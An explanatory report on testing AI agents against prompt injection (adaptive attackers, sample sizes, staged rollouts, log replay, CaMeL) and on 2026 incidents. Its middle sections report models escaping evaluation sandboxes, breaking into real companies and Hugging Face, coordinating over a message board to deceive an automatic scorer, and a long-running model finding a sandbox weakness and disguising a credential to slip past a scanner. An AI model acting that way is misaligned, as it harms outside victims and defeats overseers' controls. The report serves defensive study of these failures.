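One attempt is enough to test a fixed limit in the harness, but the same test of the model can give different results each time. If planted instructions succeed in 5 of 100 attempts before an upgrade and in 7 of 100 after it, the new model may be easier to attack, or the difference may be chance. To tell which, a team needs to repeat the same set of tests, called a *regression suite*, after every change and run each test enough times.

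### What a suite contains

Dehghantanha describes most of the parts. For the email assistant they would be:

- *Fixed scenarios.* Each scenario states the starting conditions, the hostile text, the effect the attacker wants and when the run ends.
- *Recorded versions.* Every result carries the version of the model, its settings, a hash of the prompts and the list of tools. Without these, nobody can tell which change caused a difference.
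- *A clean start.* The test program clears the assistant's memory between runs, so that one attack cannot affect the next.
- *Outcomes judged by actions.* A program inspects the tool requests, changed files and network traffic. An assistant that writes "I can't share that" and then emails the customer list has failed.
- *A release rule.* The team decides in advance which results will stop a release.

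The system under test should never grade its own test results. Dehghantanha also suggests that people check 10 to 20 per cent of the automatic verdicts, and that a partly successful attack should normally count against the system.

The suite also needs ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass every attack test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a protocol for testing defences outside the model, therefore measures how much useful work the agent still does and how often it asks the user for approval.

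Dehghantanha's main measure is the *unsafe action rate*, the share of scenarios in which the agent breaks a safety rule. Dehghantanha gives an example of a release rule, that this rate must not rise by more than 2 percentage points for any kind of attack, but does not test it.

### What a two-point rule costs

The survey also gives 100 runs per kind of attack as a possible budget, which is too few for the rule. If attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time against both the old and the new version, then with 100 runs of each, chance alone would make the new version look more than 2 points worse about one time in five. Dehghantanha's classification has eight kinds of attack, so a harmless update would break the rule for at least one of them about 85 per cent of the time. The rule would also miss some harmful updates. If the true success rate for one kind of attack rose from 5 to 9 per cent, the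 new version would still pass that test about a third of the time.

The usual formula for the number of runs needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent in a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 5 per cent from 7 per cent, the team needs 7.84 × 0.1126 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,200 runs of each version.

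| Old rate | New rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | about 760 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 22% | about 6,500 |

Testing eight kinds of attack at 2,200 runs each takes 17,600 runs per version. The team can reuse the old version's results if nothing else has changed, which halves the number of runs needed.

The formula also requires independent runs. A team that repeats 22 hostile emails 100 times each has its 2,200 runs, but it has learned little about any emails other than those 22. Adding scenarios is usually more useful than adding repetitions.

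The rule has two other weaknesses that more test runs would not fix. It allows the attack success rate to rise from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent, a fivefold increase, unless the operator also limits the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Small rises can also add up over several releases, as new theft paths can, unless the operator compares each version with the last one that had a full review.

### When no attack succeeds

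A perfect score still leaves some risk. According to the *rule of three*, if no attack succeeds in *n* independent runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 such runs, the limit is about 1 per cent, because if attacks succeeded 1 per cent of the time, the probability of all 300 failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

A 1 per cent attack success rate matters for an assistant that reads strangers' emails, because an attacker can keep trying. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 runs without a successful attack.

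The limit covers only attacks like those in the suite. An attacker who knows that these fail will write different ones.

### Why a fixed suite flatters a defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes for 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users who try to make a model break its rules. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually in tests against a fixed collection of known attacks or a weak automatic search.

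The researchers attacked each of the 12 defences with a program that writes several versions of a hostile text, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best versions to write the next batch. For most of the defences, this raised the attack's success rate above 90 per cent.

Two of the defences rely on the prompt. One marks off the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95 per cent. One successful text presented the attacker's goal as an access check that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against that attack, because the text makes the attacker's goal look like a step in carrying out the request. Against MetaSecAlign,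 a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate was 2 per cent for fixed attacks and 96 per cent for adaptive ones.

Human attackers did better than the automatic search. More than 500 people competed to break the same kinds of defence. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

The program could try many texts in each scenario and needed only one success, so these rates do not mean that nine hostile emails in ten would work. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, let them see the filter's confidence scores. Security researchers commonly assume a well-informed attacker, but a criminal writing to a company's support address sees much less. The experiment shows what a determined attacker could eventually find, nearly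 all of which the fixed collections missed.

An operator's own suite can mislead in the same way. If the team fixes every failure the suite reveals, after a year the assistant will pass partly because the team has tuned it to those particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence sound, and can only show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

### Which defences have held since

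Later work has repeated the finding and clarified the exceptions. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites its attacks to suit each defence, tested ten defences. One of them, PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0 per cent of the adaptive ones succeed. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts what the agent's tools may do, remained effective against the adaptive attacks.

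*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at secrets in the model's input. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a filter in the application's code checked each answer before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02 per cent, but it does not strictly apply, because each attack built on earlier ones. Code can also find a known secret in an answer more easily than it can recognise a customer's correspondence.

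Both results support the earlier advice to put fixed limits where the model cannot override them. A team can probably rely on a pass for a limit in the harness until somebody changes the harness, but it can rely on a pass for the model's resistance only until somebody finds a better attack.

### A pass depends on the attacker

Attackers improve as models improve. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker while keeping the target the same. They used 16 copies of an attacking model in eight teams of two. The copies shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far, and each could test up to 20 hostile texts, for a maximum of 320 per scenario.

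The test used 100 scenarios. In one, an assistant books a tutoring session, and the booking tool's answer contains an instruction to record a made-up blood pressure reading. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows a stranger's instruction at all, rather than whether it recognises a dangerous one. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

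| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |

Gemini 4 Argon has a perfect score in two columns. A team that had only the weaker attackers would have recorded 100 clean scenarios, and the rule of three would have put the remaining risk at about 3 per cent. An attacker as capable as Argon itself got through in 13 per cent of scenarios, and in 34 per cent with more attempts. Argon had not changed between the columns. (In another set of runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash did beat Argon in about 1 per cent of scenarios.)

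Attacks are even more effective when the attacker builds on its earlier successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 34 per cent of scenarios when Argon used a fixed list of strategies, but in only 5 per cent when Argon started with an empty list and added to it after each success.

The figures overstate the risk of theft for a customer who uses Gemini with its usual defences. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate defences that Google normally runs around its models, and a model that would record a blood pressure reading may still refuse a harmful action. In a smaller test with those defences on, an attacker running on the open model GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts at each. An existing public attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80.

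That comparison matters to operators because the public tool is the kind they can get. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep their adaptive attackers private because they fear misuse. An operator's attack suite is therefore probably weaker than the best attacks its suppliers know of.

### Automated attackers at OpenAI and Google

Developers have begun to run such attackers routinely. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score. It attacks the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which can read pages, click and type as the user would. OpenAI aims to find working attacks and defend against them before criminals use them.

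GPT-Red, the attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this to the training of new models. It sends a hostile text, watches the response and tries again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) says that failed attacks "get discarded" and the ones that work "get pushed harder". OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models, so each side faced a stronger opponent as the other improved. OpenAI says this training used computing power comparable to some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text.

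OpenAI credits GPT-Red with a large improvement. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as the company's leading model four months earlier. In Gray Swan's independent test of indirect injection, the two models were almost level. The tests cover different kinds of attack, so both results can be correct. But a customer whose assistant reads strangers' emails faces indirect injection, and would have been wrong to expect a sixfold improvement.

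Google DeepMind's swarm is an experiment, and Kurakin and colleagues do not present it as a routine check on Google's products. They do conclude that defences may need "proactive, automated red-teaming" to keep up with more capable attackers. (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.)

Neither company's testing covers the tools and data that a customer connects, so the operator of the email assistant still has to attack its own configuration. It can use both a fixed suite of attacks and an adaptive attacker. The fixed suite is good at showing that something has changed, because its attacks are the same each time. The adaptive attacker better shows how well the system resists attack, and the team adds each of its successful attacks to the fixed suite. Dehghantanha advises adding real incidents too, and rotating hidden variants of the scenarios so that developers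 do not tune the system to the test.

Each result from an adaptive attack test needs a label giving the attacker used and the number of attempts it was allowed. Otherwise, a team that upgrades its attacker and its assistant in the same month may blame the assistant for a worse score that the stronger attacker caused. The team can avoid this mistake by also running the new attacker on the old version of the assistant.

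### Releasing in stages

Tests before release leave out much that happens in use, so careful teams expose a new version to real traffic gradually. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber does this for a safeguard around its customer-facing agents. The safeguard is a small model that reads each request and each answer, compares them with a written list of what the agent is for, and blocks whatever falls outside. Uber's staff revise the list as the agents and the attacks on them change. A revision goes through five stages:

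1. *Freeze.* The team copies the revised list into a fixed version, which stays the same through all later stages.
2. *Test.* The new version must meet set thresholds on three collections of examples: clear cases, attacks and borderline cases, and a sample of real traffic. The team holds back the examples that prompted the revision, because the new list would naturally do well on those.
3. *Run unseen.* After a person has approved it, the new version judges a sample of live requests in parallel with the old one. Only the old version's decisions take effect. Engineers call this *shadow mode*.
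4. *Limited rollout.* The new version makes real decisions for a small part of the traffic.
5. *Full release or reversal.* If results get worse at any point, the team stops and keeps or restores the old version.

When the old and new versions of a safeguard disagree in shadow mode, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. Suppose the new version would block 40 of 10,000 requests that the old one would allow, and they agree on the rest. Those 40 may be attacks that the old version missed, or they may be legitimate requests. Uber has a stronger model judge such cases without seeing the safeguard's decision. People then decide the cases where the model and the safeguard disagree, along with some where they agree, since both can be wrong.

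Pal and colleagues report that in production the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 1 per cent of legitimate interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2 per cent of those it should stop. These are the company's own figures, and they concern users who attack the agent directly. The evaluation left out indirect injection and the actions an agent takes before it answers. The release procedure applies to the email assistant more readily than the error rates do.

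Shadow mode suits a safeguard because a safeguard only decides whether to allow or block. A new version of the assistant is harder to test this way because it has to act. It cannot send each customer a second reply, so it needs simulated tools. Once it does something the live version did not, the results those tools return are only guesses about what would have happened next.

A limited rollout finds faults that ordinary customers trigger, but it reveals little about how the system handles attacks. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 emails a day, one in 100,000 is hostile, and the new version handles 1 per cent of them. The new version will receive a hostile email about once in 1,000 days. Two weeks without a successful attack is therefore no evidence that it resists attacks, so the attack tests have to come before the rollout.

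Restoring the old version does not remove what the new version saved to memory. To remove those entries, the operator needs a copy of the memory from before the release, or a record of which version wrote each entry.

### What old logs can establish about a new model

A company that has run its assistant for a year has thousands of records of real work, and would like to use them to judge a new model before deploying it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out when this is valid. In their method, a program gives the new model exactly the input that the old one received at the first step of a logged task. If the new model takes the same action, the log shows what came back, and the program goes on to the next step. If the new model takes the same action as the old one at every step, the outcome would have been the same.

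The log is evidence only up to the first action where the new model differs from the old one. If the new model looks up another order or words a reply differently, the log has no record of what would have followed. The company then has to run the task again or state the best and worst possible outcomes.

Suppose the new model repeats the old one's actions in 600 of 1,000 logged tasks, and 6 of those 600 ended in harm. The outcomes of the other 400 are unknown because the new model acts differently in them. Its harm rate could be anywhere from 0.6 per cent (6 ÷ 1,000), if none of the 400 would end in harm, to 40.6 per cent (406 ÷ 1,000), if all of them would. That range is too wide to support a decision, but only the 400 tasks, or a random sample of them, need new runs.

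When Zhao and colleagues tried this with a real change of model, it saved no work. The new model reproduced none of 99 logged tasks, so every task needed a new run from the beginning. The original model reproduced all of them when given its own recorded inputs and random seeds (the numbers that determine a model's random choices), so the replay worked and the difference came from the new model.

The experiment used one family of open models working at a command line, where there are many ways to do the same job. An assistant with a few simple tools might repeat the same actions more often, though two models will rarely write the same email word for word. With a hosted model, even the old version may fail to reproduce its own log, because outputs can depend on how the provider groups requests for processing. An operator should check whether the old version can reproduce its log before attributing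 a difference to the new model.

Replay also assumes that only the model changes. Customers may well keep writing the same kinds of email, but attackers adapt. The hostile emails in last year's log were written against last year's model, so a new model that handles them all exactly as before has only passed another fixed test suite. The logs are still a good source of realistic tasks, into which testers can insert new attacks.

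## What did the incidents of 2026 show about reviews at AI developers?

Before releasing a model, developers also test how well it can carry out attacks. The test environment has its own tools, credentials and connections, so it needs a security review too. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. To measure what the models could do, both companies had switched off safeguards from their public products, which left the test environment as the main barrier.

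### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and they attacked real systems they found online.

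In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry removed it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application.

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. They took place in six runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of how often a model attacks outsiders when it can, because Anthropic selected runs in which the model could have obtained internet access but does not say how many had an open connection.

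The last check had assumed that the environment was sealed, and Anthropic doesn't trace the error to any later change. But the testing around it had changed. Anthropic began these evaluations in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 40 exercises, then added more tests as models became more capable. It now says that an environment containing only fictional targets can look low-risk, and that developers must reconsider that judgment as models improve.

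Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but nobody noticed them until after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its records on 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

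The three models also responded differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise, which may account for some of the difference.

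The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Sealing the environment would not have prevented this, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

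Each agent worked in a separate sandbox without direct internet access. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, a package store that it hosted. This created an indirect way out, because Artifactory could contact outside addresses. It also gave the agents a place to leave messages for one another. The technical report by OpenAI shows how much staff had seen before the attack:

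| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory, after taking administrator control of it in June | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes that staff had identified |
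| 7 July | | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Investigated an alert, stopped the test and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

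The restart on 7 July is the most instructive decision for reviewers of changed systems. Staff had found a serious break-in and rebuilt Artifactory, the component responsible. On 6 July, three attempts by agents to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed, so it would probably have passed a test of the old route. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents had found another route. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together through a message board. The repair addressed flaws in Artifactory but not the agents' reasons for attacking it.

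One reason was that some tasks appear to be impossible. ExploitGym included 198 tasks (22 per cent of its 898) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training was another reason. The research model had trained while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through Artifactory. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had increased over the course of one of the model's training runs. Training sometimes rewarded such attempts, because they helped agents finish tasks. A flaw in one environment had therefore helped to make the model more likely to exploit flaws in the next environment.

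METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6 per cent used the board and at most about 3.5 per cent joined the attack.

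OpenAI reports that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. If so, storing the answers more securely would not have removed the incentive.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's repairs, so it doesn't show whether the repairs work.

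In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran the models with the harness and system prompt from its public products. Their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This is another sign that security depends heavily on the harness.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a problem that the company noticed during limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work on one task for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the behaviour.

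Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on Slack, while the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not block it. Controls that checked one action at a time could approve each step and miss what the whole sequence would do.

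OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions over long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. It gives no counts. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out. The severity rating therefore seems to reflect the outcome as well as the behaviour.

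The recreated runs did not always follow the original ones, so they are limited evidence, as any replay is. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. That statement covers internal use of this model, not the ExploitGym tests.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says both had resumed with new safeguards. A classifier now looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It can block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal evaluations and found configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

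Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now receive a list of practices, to which Anthropic has asked them to commit:

- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision and with instructions to stop if it escapes.
- Confirm that the task is possible.
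- State what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, whereas "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes beyond its scope.

The company also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments still needed a manual review, and others were waiting for a better classifier.

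Some of the largest changes came before the incidents. In April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside firms.

Also in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month, because staff were creating environments faster than the company could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks, configuration errors and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each repaired environment needed recertification before returning to training.

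To test the effect of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the original model nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. This is better evidence than the incidents alone that a training fault can later become a security problem, although the simulations and the analysis are Anthropic's own.

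OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Restarting any model requires a separate decision for each kind of work, with conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. OpenAI does not automatically clear lower-risk cyber evaluations. It describes these conditions only in outline, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

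Under a new, more specific rule, OpenAI staff are expected to pause an activity if the company's monitor raises a severe alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, before this rule, on-call staff found the cause of an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it made that judgement already knowing about the attack.

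OpenAI also plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environments. It warns in its report that security guarantees can fail because of human error or because seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. This resembles the argument for reviewing combinations of changes, but OpenAI presents it as a general lesson and does not identify such a combination as the cause of this attack.

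### The official practices of October 2026

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

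The document defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. A successful prompt injection does not count by itself, because an attacker gave the instruction. The Hugging Face attack fits the definition well. Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify, because the prompts told the models to attack and set no limits on where to look.

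According to The National Law Review's summary of the practices, an organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and should start or resume the work only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, which is necessary when a developer carries out more than 100,000, but the organisation then has to decide which runs are similar enough to share one. A new model, outside environment or network connection would be a sensible reason for another assessment.

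The practices also set out what should happen before a restart:

1. Rebuild the affected parts from versions that the organisation has verified.
2. Fix or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited.
3. Check that monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work.
4. Verify that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
5. Record the decision and the risk that remains.

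These steps would have improved the decision of 7 July, but a replay alone would probably have supported the restart, since the old route no longer worked. Another of the practices, having responders look for hidden communication channels and investigate similar agents, may have helped more. Approval by senior leaders adds little if they don't know about the message board.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, but should use AI systems only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. Letting a model probe its own sandbox, as Anthropic instructs, therefore requires a second barrier. Anthropic recommends running the probe without internet access, ideally inside another sandbox.

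The document has no legal force, but The National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guidance to cover AI.

In a December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that the NIST document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The document advises developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised, but victims depend on the developer to notice the break-in. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected it on their own.

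### Would reviewing changes have prevented the incidents?

The table considers four of the failures. The second and third columns are inferences from the published accounts.

| Failure | Check that could have found it | Would a change have triggered the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's test environment had internet access | Try to connect before the first run | Only if each new environment counts as a change |
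| The rebuilt Artifactory still offered a way out | Let capable agents attack it under supervision | Yes, because OpenAI had just rebuilt it |
| Agents exchanged messages through Artifactory | Monitor what agents write to shared services | Probably not, because they used access that they already had |
| The long-running model worked around restrictions | Test it on tasks as long as the real ones | Yes, because the model was new, but the existing tests missed the behaviour |

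The rebuilt Artifactory is the clearest case for reviewing changes. OpenAI knew what had changed and had a clear point at which to decide whether to resume. A broader attack test at that point would have had a reasonable chance of finding the remaining route, because the agents found it quickly.

Anthropic's error is a reason to check the running system before use, even if nothing has changed. Comparing the environment with its approved version would not have revealed the open connection if the approved version already had it, but simply trying to connect would have.

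Model behaviour is harder to foresee. A reviewer with a good diagram could have marked Artifactory as a shared service with a route to the internet, and asked what would happen if an agent took control of it. The reviewer would not have been able to predict from the diagram that hundreds of agents would cooperate to deceive a scorer, but could have recommended blocking the route without knowing why an agent might use it. Such fixed limits are less useful when a task requires internet access, as in the UK test of Mythos 5. The operator then depends more on the model's behaviour and on a monitor that can stop it.

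The published cases cannot show how often reviews of changes succeed, because nearly all of them are failures and most of the evidence comes from the companies responsible. Anthropic's April review found faults in more than a tenth of its training environments, which suggests that checking a large stock of changing components is worthwhile. But it missed some faults when human reviewers dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

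## Can reviews keep up, and what lowers the load?

Anthropic could halt changes to its training environments for about a month, but a company whose customers use its assistant every day can rarely stop changing it for that long. If its reviewers can handle ten changes a week and twenty arrive, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 130 after a quarter. Long before then, reviewers halve the time they spend on each change, developers describe changes as routine to avoid the queue, and managers grant exceptions. Staff still rely on the resulting approvals, though they are now weak evidence that a change is secure.

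### Review under pressure at one company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured the pressure on reviews in ordinary programming in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Among developers active for at least three months, the average per developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

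The company's total rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

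If the 89 per cent also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

This is good evidence that people review less thoroughly when volume grows, at least at this company, but it doesn't show that security suffered. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But their measures would miss a security hole that nobody had yet exploited. The study also covers code in general, and most code changes don't affect the attack surface.

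Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories and found that another person had reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without explicit review.

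US officials disagree about how much human involvement is realistic. MeriTalk (2026) reports that at a discussion in Washington on 21 October, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be "in the loop". Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to monitor AI agents continuously, restrict their privileges and have them report back. The two were discussing how to supervise agents at work, but staff shortages limit reviews of changes in the same way.

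### Designs that limit what a change can do

Rojas's proposal relies on *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. Under a related principle, refusal by default, the harness blocks every action that no rule allows. For example, the limit on the email assistant's order lookup applies no matter how the prompt changes. If a supplier adds a tool to its MCP server, the assistant can't use the tool until somebody allows it. Reviewers can then concentrate on changes to the credentials and rules.

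CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further by separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that plans actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

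1. *Plan.* A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder.
2. *Run.* An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program and calls the tools.
3. *Extract.* A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. *Label.* The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The address inherits the email's label as untrusted.
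5. *Check.* Before the reminder goes out, a rule written in code examines the labels. If the address is not on a trusted list, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

Hostile text in the email cannot add a step, because the program is written before any model reads the email. The text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the last two steps are necessary. An operator can therefore connect another untrusted source without letting its text change the plan.

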